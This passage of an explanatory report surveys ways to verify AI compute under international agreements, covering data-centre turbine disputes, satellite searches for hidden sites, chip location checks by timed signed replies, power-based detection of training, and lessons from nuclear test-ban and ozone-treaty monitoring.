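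Sources disagree about whether xAI was breaking a permit. The Federation of American Scientists says that the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that its 35 turbines clearly violated them. DeSmog reports that xAI had no permit and first applied for one in January 2025, which fits better with the company's own argument that it did not need one.

The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025. WREG, a Memphis television station, quoted xAI saying the plant would have lower emissions than any other of its kind in the country. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines, which is consistent with the permit. Environmental and civil rights groups appealed the permit, but the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 on 15 December to end the appeal, according to Tri-State Defender. Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies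 appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025) reports that the board dismissed the appeal as moot, which leaves open how many turbines had been running that spring. xAI told WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines at the site.

A similar dispute followed at Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines supply Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used a thermal camera on a drone to check whether the turbines were running. The state regulator accepted that they needed no permit because they were temporary and stood on trailers. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI, alleging that at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts were operating illegally. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that 69 turbines were in dispute by October.

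On 30 October a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under the state's rules and allowed the case to continue. She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop using them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). A thermal image can show which turbines are hot, but the case is mainly about whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit.

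The lawsuit's figures imply an average of about 18 megawatts per turbine, so 20 turbines of that kind that look hot in such images could supply up to about 370 megawatts. The actual amount could be much lower, because a turbine can run below full power.

### Searching for undeclared sites

All these estimates start with a known address. To find an unannounced data centre, an analyst has to pick it out from every other building in a region, and whether that works depends mainly on the size of the site.

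*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if the owner doesn't try to hide them. Its main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies images of buildings. The program recognised every test site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The threshold comes from this one analysis, so a better search might find smaller sites.

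Cooling equipment explains why size matters so much.

| Size in H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Where similar cooling is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small units beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

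A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a group of towers beside a small building is suspicious. But small buildings are very common, and at that rate a region with a million of them would have 30,000 with towers. The analyst would have to narrow the list using the number and shape of the towers, as well as the generators and the power supply.

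Electricity records have a similar problem. Data centres usually draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices, which use far more power by day. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines, which are full of computers. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an American government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. It also cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. A steady load of 10 megawatts therefore justifies a closer look but is weak evidence of AI computing.

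Sites also look different from country to country. Epoch AI notes that substations are usually outdoors in the United States but often indoors in China. The Federation of American Scientists found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates too. A search program trained on American sites could miss indoor substations.

Epoch AI estimates that by early December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since the project concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and many sites below 100 megawatts may have attracted no attention.

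Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that an owner can hardly hide the huge chillers that a large site needs. Amazon's standard data centres are a partial exception, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. An owner might also try to hide a site by releasing its heat into a river, or by building next to a factory that already has cooling towers and a large power supply. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searches cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

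Such a site would still leave other traces. The invented 140-megawatt site would cost about $5.3 billion at Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Its owner would have to hide the purchase of 100,000 chips, the work of many builders and engineers, and the building itself.

Splitting the chips among several sites makes each one less conspicuous. Twenty 7-megawatt sites would have the same total IT power as the 140-megawatt site, but each would be below the 10-megawatt threshold. Chips that do more computing per megawatt also help an evader. At the Omaha site's projected ratio for 2028, 10 megawatts would support the equivalent of about 23,000 H100s, more than twice the number in the current estimate. The amount of computing that satellites can miss will therefore grow even if they remain just as good at finding a 10-megawatt site.

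For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also treat satellite images as a supplement, and expect whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence to help find hidden sites. Most of these measures are still proposals, but they would use evidence that satellites don't record. For example, an order for 100,000 chips could still be traced even if a river hid the data centre's heat.

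## Checking where AI chips are and what they are computing

A sales record shows who bought an AI chip, but the buyer can resell it or ship it to another country. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described such chips as straightforward to smuggle and listed checking their location as an unsolved problem. Since then, researchers have worked on how to tell where a particular chip is and whether it is training a model or serving users, neither of which photographs of a building can show.

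### Timing a signed reply

To locate a chip, a trusted server at a known place sends it a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. The distance d in kilometres is therefore at most

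d = 200 × (t − p) / 2

where t is the round trip in milliseconds and p is the time the chip spends signing. If p is negligible, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. A server that does not know p can set it to zero, which adds 100 kilometres to the limit for each millisecond of signing but never makes it too small.

Congestion and indirect routes also delay messages, which increases the calculated distance limit but leaves the chip inside it. To tighten the limit, the server can repeat the question many times and use only the fastest reply. Radio and laser links through air or space are an exception, because their signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip might use one, the safe limit for a 10-millisecond round trip is 1,500 kilometres.

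Suppose a company says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets a reply in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server if the signal travelled at the speed of light in optical fibre, or within 900 if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The island of Hainan in southern China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A reply after 40 milliseconds only places the chip within 4,000 kilometres at the fibre speed, a range that includes much of southern China. But a chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection could also reply that slowly, so a slow reply is only weak evidence of smuggling.

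Using several servers narrows down where the chip could be, because it must lie within the distance limit of each one. If two servers 1,600 kilometres apart both get replies from the chip in 10 milliseconds, their circles overlap in a region 400 kilometres wide and 1,200 kilometres long, with about a tenth of the area of either circle.

Researchers have estimated the positions of computers from network delays since at least 2001, according to *D-GATE* (2023). *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites a method accurate to a few hundred metres. Light travels that far in a few millionths of a second or less, so the speed of light alone cannot give that accuracy. Such methods rely on measurements of how delay relates to distance on a particular network, and they work best when nobody is trying to disguise a computer's location. For AI chips, *Near-Term Verification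 Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) mentions a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 but gives no accuracy figure. Export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in, so an error of 100 kilometres would often be acceptable.

### What the result depends on

The delay gives the distance to whatever holds the secret key. If someone extracts the key, another machine in a permitted country can answer in the chip's place, and the timing will look correct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security problem and expects chips to need better protection against tampering. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores fingerprinting, which identifies an individual processor from small physical differences between chips.

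The servers need protection too, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an operator could use unusually fast lines to make a chip seem closer than it is, if the server converts delay into distance using the speed of ordinary internet routes. Using the physical limit on signal speed instead prevents this, but the server can then only place the chip within a larger region. A dense network of servers near the countries of concern recovers some of the lost precision.

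A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to the server, so smugglers could move chips before anyone first switches them on, and the server would record only that it got no response. The lack of a response becomes informative if a registry lists where and when each chip should have started work. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposed AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

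Other data can support the timing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests checking the result against records of the network's equipment, though it considers these records insufficient on their own. It also discusses timing signals through satellites, which would probably require the chip's owner to install antennas.

### Proposals, Nvidia's position and the law

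Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay-based checks would cost under $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They also consider methods that need no new software. For example, the American export control agency could pick chip serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. An owner who had moved the chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

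Looking at the equipment may not be enough to confirm that the chips are there. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. A dummy with the right sticker still can't sign a random number with the missing chip's key.

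Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks based on communication delays between its chips and its servers, starting with Blackwell chips. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the tool can show which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia did not say whether it would help against smuggling. Customers choose whether to use the tool, so a smuggler could leave it off.

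The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes his account of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account. Both statements could be true, because measuring a delay is easy but nobody has tried it on millions of chips whose owners may want to mislead the server.

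The act does not specify a method, so a company could comply by allowing inspections, signing a statement about where its chips are, or using timed signals. These methods differ greatly as evidence. A signed statement is only another claim by the company being checked, although it may make lying a crime. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found timed signals to be the cheapest option.

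The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The act would reveal where chips are but would not give anyone the power to switch them off.

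### Why training and serving look different

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is doing. AI chips are mainly used to train models and to serve them, which means running finished models to answer users' requests.

In large-scale training, thousands of chips work through each step together. They calculate how the model's numbers should change, then exchange the results before starting the next step. They draw more power during the calculation than during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second. When a model is answering users' requests, the requests arrive at irregular times and the software regroups them at every step, so power rises and falls without a steady rhythm.

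Network traffic differs for the same reason. Training sends large bursts of data between chips at every step, while serving mostly moves short texts in and out of the site, although serving a large model spread over several chips also requires traffic between them.

Even a single chip behaves differently in training than in serving. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the chip's power draw dips briefly and deeply when it writes changes into the model. Serving has no such step. Training also needs about three times as much calculation as serving for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, consider this the hardest difference to hide.

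### Experiments on recognising the workload

Most of these experiments use a classifier trained on labelled recordings of different workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted workloads and flagged anything that did not resemble them. The table compares the four studies. A GPU is a graphics processor, the most common kind of AI chip, and the H200 is one of Nvidia's data-centre models.

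| Study | Measurement | Hardware | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors built into the chip, once a second | 9 GPU models, up to 8 GPUs at a time | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cable, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 930 recordings, 17 language models | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models |
| Kimpson | Probe on the power cable, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | Detected all 188 training episodes mixed into serving |
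| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter for a whole site, 20 readings a second | None (simulation) | Simulated five-minute records | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training |

The classifier's accuracy depends on what was missing from its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model, accuracy on that model was above 99% in every case. But the training data still included the same programs running on the other eight models, so this tested only whether the classifier could handle new hardware. When they left out a program instead, average accuracy was 97.6%. A classifier trained on just one consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

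Kimpson ran a harder test by applying two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings from the same type of GPU. One mistook every recording of the chip reading users' prompts for training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed a run in which training and serving shared the chip. An accuracy of 97% in one laboratory did not carry over to another experiment with different ordinary workloads.

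Deliberately disguising training lowers detection rates further. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43 to 87% of training under the hardest disguises it had not been trained on. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, the hardest of four disguises reduced detection to between 48 and 88%, but an extra rule that checks for the dip in power raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so an operator who used them would need more chips or more time.

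Kimpson's method flags whatever differs from the declared work, so it does not require guessing disguises in advance. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including disguised training, and typically raised the alarm 3 seconds after hidden training began. But it depends on complete and honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. In a smaller check, the method used a reference recorded on one day and flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

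A corrupted reference is more dangerous than those failures because it is less obvious. If an operator secretly runs training on a chip while inspectors record its normal work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm during either honest or hidden work. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the difficult part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works. These tests should resemble the training an operator might hide, because a detector with a corrupted reference may still catch the most obvious kind.

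### From the laboratory to a working data centre

None of the four studies monitored a working data centre running other people's jobs. Rahman and Tajdari rented some of their processors in the cloud, but they ran their own programs on them. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters, and the largest model that Gargiulo and Kulp tested had 21 billion. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, and it is still unknown how well a detector built for one chip works on a large group.

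Some evidence comes from real sites. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which found systematic differences in power use between training and serving. The study was meant to help plan energy use, so nobody was hiding anything and it did not test a detector. Kimpson and colleagues note that large training runs cause power swings big enough for grid operators to treat them as an engineering problem. These observations make it plausible that a meter at the site's power supply could detect the pattern of power swings from a large run.

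Kimpson and colleagues had to rely on simulation for the meter itself. They modelled a site where one large job used 90% of the computing power, and asked whether they could tell from a meter's readings if that job was training or serving. This required at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A billing meter that stores one value every 15 minutes would average out the cycle. The cycle also drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so they borrowed a sonar method that follows a tone as its pitch changes.

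The simulated meter caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each five-minute period. The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of these periods. Over a whole day, the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, even with the chance of a false alarm cut to 0.1% per run. In small tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing.

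These results depend on how well the simulation imitates serving, and the researchers had to choose many of its settings themselves. They cautiously made serving noisier than they expected it to be, but real sites may produce patterns that the simulation leaves out. The method also detects regular cycles regardless of their cause, so a scientific simulation that alternates between calculating and exchanging data at the same pace could trigger it.

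### Sensors at the site

The built-in sensors that Rahman and Tajdari used cost nothing extra, but the operator's software reads them and could report false values. Equipment that the operator cannot alter would remove this weakness. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds: analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power, and network recorders, which copy the data that passes between chips.

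Network recorders could give much more detail, because the traffic from a declared training run should match what the same program produces elsewhere. But this would require software that can show from the recorded traffic that the chips ran only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Suitable recorders and tamper-proof enclosures also still need to be developed or found among existing products.

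Power sensors give less detail but can limit how much undeclared work took place. The idea, called compute accounting, is to add up what the declared work should have used and see what is left over. If H is the undeclared work in chip-hours, then

H ≤ (E − E₀) / q

where E is the energy the meter recorded, E₀ is the least energy that the declared work and idle chips could have used, and q is the least extra power that a chip would draw if it was doing hidden work instead of idling.

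A hypothetical site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The operator declares 6.5 million hours of work at 1 kilowatt per chip and 0.7 million idle hours at 0.2 kilowatts, for a total of 6.64 gigawatt-hours. The meter reading matches this total. But if the declared work could have used 3% less energy than stated, 0.195 gigawatt-hours could have gone to undeclared work. Since a working chip draws 0.8 kilowatts more than an idle one, that is enough for about 240,000 chip-hours of undeclared work, or about 340 chips running it all month.

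A more accurate figure for the declared work lowers the limit. If the uncertainty falls from 3% to 0.5%, the same calculation leaves room for only about 56 chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives such a cautious upper limit from a power record. Kimpson, one of its authors, notes that the limit becomes much lower if the verifier can rerun the declared work. The verifier must also know how fast the work should have run, since an operator could declare an inefficient job and use the spare time for something else.

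### Recomputing a sample of the work

Repeating all of the training would take as much computing as the original run, so proposals call for checking only a sample. The operator saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the data and program used between them. It also gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each copy when it is saved, so that later changes can be detected. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, reruns each one from the copy saved at its start, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

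A small sample can be enough. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of intervals are false, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. If training had 10,000 intervals, those checks would cover about 0.6% of the work. If 1% are false, the verifier needs 299 checks for the same chance. An operator who falsifies fewer intervals is harder to catch but gains less computing for other uses.

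The same computation can give slightly different results when it is repeated, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. These differences grow over many steps, so the verifier must either accept small mismatches or make the software perform every operation in a fixed order. Baker and colleagues also think tests are needed to detect data and programs designed to pass a partial check.

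Recomputation shows that the declared work happened but cannot rule out other work, so it has to be combined with compute accounting or another measurement of the whole site. Only three of the eight agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include recomputation, while four include sensors outside the chips.

### Secrecy, false alarms and changing work

Companies and governments will object that this monitoring exposes valuable secrets. Rahman and Tajdari reply that power and temperature readings contain no model, data or program, which is largely true of readings taken once a second. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who recovered the design and even the contents of models from chips' physical signals. The fastest sensors are therefore the most intrusive, and they may also be unnecessary. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, and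 a site meter could take readings far less often still.

Confidential information is harder to protect with network recorders and recomputation, because both handle the model and data directly. The usual proposal is to run the check in a small computing centre that both sides have inspected and neither can enter alone, and to let only the result leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Timed replies reveal much less, because they only need to show a chip's rough location.

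Costs vary just as widely. A site meter is a single instrument, whereas a site using the probes tested so far would need one for every chip, along with inspectors to guard them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. Existing sites could add either kind of power sensor without replacing their chips, which is an advantage over security features that manufacturers have to build in.

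False alarms may be a greater obstacle than cost. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip, a rate that would produce about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips. The rate for busy chips is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The detector raised no false alarms during the half hour of serving, but this is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour. A site meter would raise fewer false alarms, about three a day if the chance is 1% every five minutes, or one in about three years if it is 0.1% for each day-long record.

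Kimpson argues that inspectors should treat an alarm the way nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to ask questions. His detector's alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and it was on for 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. After an alarm, the inspector could ask the operator to explain what the chip was doing in that period and recompute part of the work. This works if alarms are rare enough to follow up, which depends on waiting for a pattern that lasts or appears on many chips at once.

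Workloads will also change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as their calculations grow more alike. Some newer training methods already spend much of their time generating text, as serving does. A classifier built on today's recordings would need constant updating, and so would a library of declared workloads at a company that serves many models. Recomputation is less affected because it checks whether the declared calculation gives the declared result, which does not depend on what training usually looks like.

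## How monitoring regimes use the evidence

A sensor alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to ask what caused it. The nuclear test ban has a detailed procedure for this, and designs for verifying AI agreements borrow from it and from other arms control treaties.

### From a station to a bulletin

When seismic waves reach an IMS station, its equipment turns the ground motion into numbers, adds the time and a digital signature, and sends the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The signature lets the receiver check which station sent the data and whether anyone has altered them. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network's communication links carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day and were available 96.6% of the time, against a target of 99.5%. The CTBTO attributes most of the gap to power cuts and maintenance at certain stations.

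Radionuclide results take longer. A station draws air through a filter for a day, lets short-lived natural radioactivity decay for about another day, and then measures the filter for most of a third day. If the result is unusual, a laboratory in another country can measure the filter again.

The data centre issues its first automatic list of seismic events within about two hours, and improved lists after about six and twelve hours. Analysts then correct the list and publish a reviewed bulletin, currently usually after about ten days. Screening software marks the events in the bulletin that look natural, for example because they were deep or produced strong surface waves. Many events are left unmarked only because they are too small for the tests to work, so an unmarked event is not necessarily suspicious.

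A member state can also ask for a closer study of a particular event, which the treaty calls expert technical analysis. The CTBTO is still preparing the software, which will compare the event's waveforms with those of older events and estimate the forces at the source.

### Why the CTBTO gives no verdict

The treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to its member states. The data centre can calculate how well readings fit an explosion or an earthquake. To decide whether to accuse a government, someone must also judge how likely it was to cheat and how much harm a false accusation would do. Members would be unlikely to let technical staff in Vienna make those judgements.

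Some states also have evidence that the CTBTO lacks, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and records from their own seismometers. The treaty allows them to use this evidence if they collected it in line with international law. The CTBTO also depends on the states it monitors, because 89 countries host its facilities. A host might stop sending data if CTBTO staff declared it guilty.

Governments can interpret the same record differently, with no one to settle the disagreement, as happened with the event of June 2020. A government without a national centre for analysing the data also has to rely on another country's analysis. Since 2022, 17 signatories have set up or revived such a centre, and 19 have received equipment for one.

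### The network's size and funding

At the end of 2025 the network stood as follows.

| Type of facility | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations | 73 | 80 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 307 | 337 |

The largest gap is in xenon detection. Forty of the radionuclide stations are meant to measure xenon, but only 26 had certified equipment. Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the CTBTO certified another infrasound station, in Antarctica, in October 2026. Stations must be online at least 98% of the time, and this one had to meet that standard even though all the equipment arrived by ship.

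The CTBTO's budget for 2026 is 80.6 million dollars plus 58.7 million euros, with no increase on 2025, even for inflation. By the end of 2025, members had paid about 84% of that year's contributions, down from about 94% a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. Much of the equipment is reaching the end of its life. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were close to failing.

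The treaty makes each host country pay to run its own auxiliary seismic stations, including their physical security, which the CTBTO says is a significant challenge for some developing countries. A station may therefore stop sending data because its host lacks money, and an analyst would then have to decide whether the gap is suspicious.

### Asking questions and sending inspectors

In *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Chernenko that the network was originally meant to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes and can now detect explosions of 500. He expects the detection threshold to fall further but never to get close to zero, although the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. For smaller events, the treaty relies on confidence-building, consultation and on-site inspection.

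Confidence-building mainly means that states voluntarily report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, ideally in advance, so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests. A 10-tonne blast, which might explain the June 2020 signals, would be far below that level. In consultation, one state asks another to explain an event, directly or through the organisation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply.

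If the answer does not settle the matter, any member can request an inspection, based on IMS data, its own intelligence or both. An Executive Council of 51 states decides within four days, and at least 30 must vote in favour. Inspectors should arrive within six days of the request. They can search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and the council can extend this to 130. The inspected state may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the alleged test.

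The deadlines are short because the best evidence decays. Xenon-133 falls by a factor of about 2,750 in 60 days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock, falls by a factor of only 3.3, so inspectors would look for it too. CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action* also lists environmental sampling and geophysical surveys, which could find a cavity long after the gases had gone. It stresses that an inspection can refute an unfounded accusation as well as expose a hidden test.

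Of these, only the voluntary reports are available so far. The treaty comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. According to Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by August 2026. Nine of the 44 had still not ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

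Mukhatzhanova and Alvira point out in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that the CTBTO cannot pursue the American accusation against China any further. The United States has not ratified the treaty that would allow an inspection at Lop Nor, and told the United Nations in 2025 that it was not currently trying to ratify it. China has not ratified it either, so neither government has accepted the inspections that could settle their dispute.

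### The inspection exercise in Namibia

The CTBTO has held only three large-scale practice inspections, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took part in the Namibian exercise, with 150 tonnes of equipment and a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund.

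Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reports that the inspectors searched about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region, close to the largest area the treaty allows, for sites that the organisers had planted. Other participants played the inspected state and the states that had asked for the inspection. The exercise used no nuclear material, so the evidence was simulated.

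No evaluation of the exercise appears to have come out by early December 2026. A good result would show that a team can deploy quickly, divide up a large search area and keep its samples secure. It would be much weaker evidence of how a real inspection would go, since the host might delay the inspectors or restrict where they went.

### Trusting a sensor in the monitored state

Local institutions run most IMS stations, so the country under suspicion may operate the nearest instrument. The host also worries that the equipment might send out more than seismic data. Encrypting the data would stop the host from altering them unnoticed, but also from reading them. A digital signature solves both problems because the data stay readable and any change to them makes the signature invalid.

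A signature protects data only after the equipment has signed them. A host could still interfere before then, for example by feeding clean air to a radionuclide station or running heavy machinery beside a seismometer. Stations therefore keep sensors in boreholes or locked vaults fitted with seals and switches that record when someone opens them. The data stream carries a warning if a door opens or a clock drifts.

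Earthquakes provide a further check. If a host replaced the real record with one from a quiet day, the false record would lack the waves from distant earthquakes that stations worldwide had recorded on the real date. Every signatory can obtain the data and make this comparison.

The best protection against a host country interfering with its own station is to have other stations that it does not control. In an invented example, a small explosion has a 95% chance of detection at a station in the country where it happens, and a 70% chance at each of four stations abroad. If the stations' chances are independent and at least three must detect the explosion, the network finds it 90% of the time. If the host switches its own station off, the figure drops to 65%, but the gap in the record draws attention to that day.

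A real case involving Russia's radionuclide stations began on 8 August 2019, when an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. American officials later said it was a nuclear reaction that occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russian officials said their specialists had been testing an engine with a radioactive power source. Three IMS seismic stations and one infrasound station recorded the explosion.

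Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data. Those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The CTBTO said that the operators had reported communication and network problems, but Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data was entirely voluntary and that the accident was not the CTBTO's concern.

Ryabkov was right that Russia had no binding duty to send the data, because the treaty was not in force, but this does not explain why the stations stopped. Russia has eight radionuclide stations in the network. If each were down 5% of the time and the failures were independent, four or more would be down together only about 0.04% of the time. A fault in a shared national link would make this much more likely, so the figure does not prove a deliberate shutdown. But local damage from the accident cannot explain the pattern,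 because the Bilibino station is more than 4,000 kilometres from Nyonoksa.

The Dubna and Kirov stations came back online after about ten days and began sending the data they had stored. By the end of the month, Russia's own weather service had reported short-lived isotopes of barium, strontium and lanthanum in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. These isotopes form when gases from recent fission decay, so they pointed to a reactor rather than a simple radioactive heat source. Outsiders learned more about the accident from that announcement than they could have from the missing stations' data alone.

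Russia remained part of the network after the outages, although it later withdrew its ratification of the treaty. It hosts 32 of the 337 facilities, completed the last of its own in December 2023, and was still sending data to Vienna in late 2026.

### CFC-11 and eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how a treaty's members can act on readings taken outside the country responsible. It required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Governments then reported almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so emissions should have fallen slowly as they disappeared.

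Scientists can calculate the world's total emissions without knowing where they come from:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount in the air / lifetime

CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average. If the amount falls more slowly than expected from this natural loss, someone is releasing more gas. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. A simple model of the atmosphere implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. More detailed simulations suggested that the rise could have been as little as half that, because changes in the stratosphere might also have slowed the decline.

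To find the source, researchers needed stations close enough to record individual plumes. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used one on the South Korean island of Jeju and one on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They ran transport models backwards, as analysts had done for the ruthenium cloud of 2017. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The network had too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

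The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted foam makers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. Their statements did not depend on wind models, so they independently supported the atmospheric evidence, and they showed that the gas was being used to make foam.

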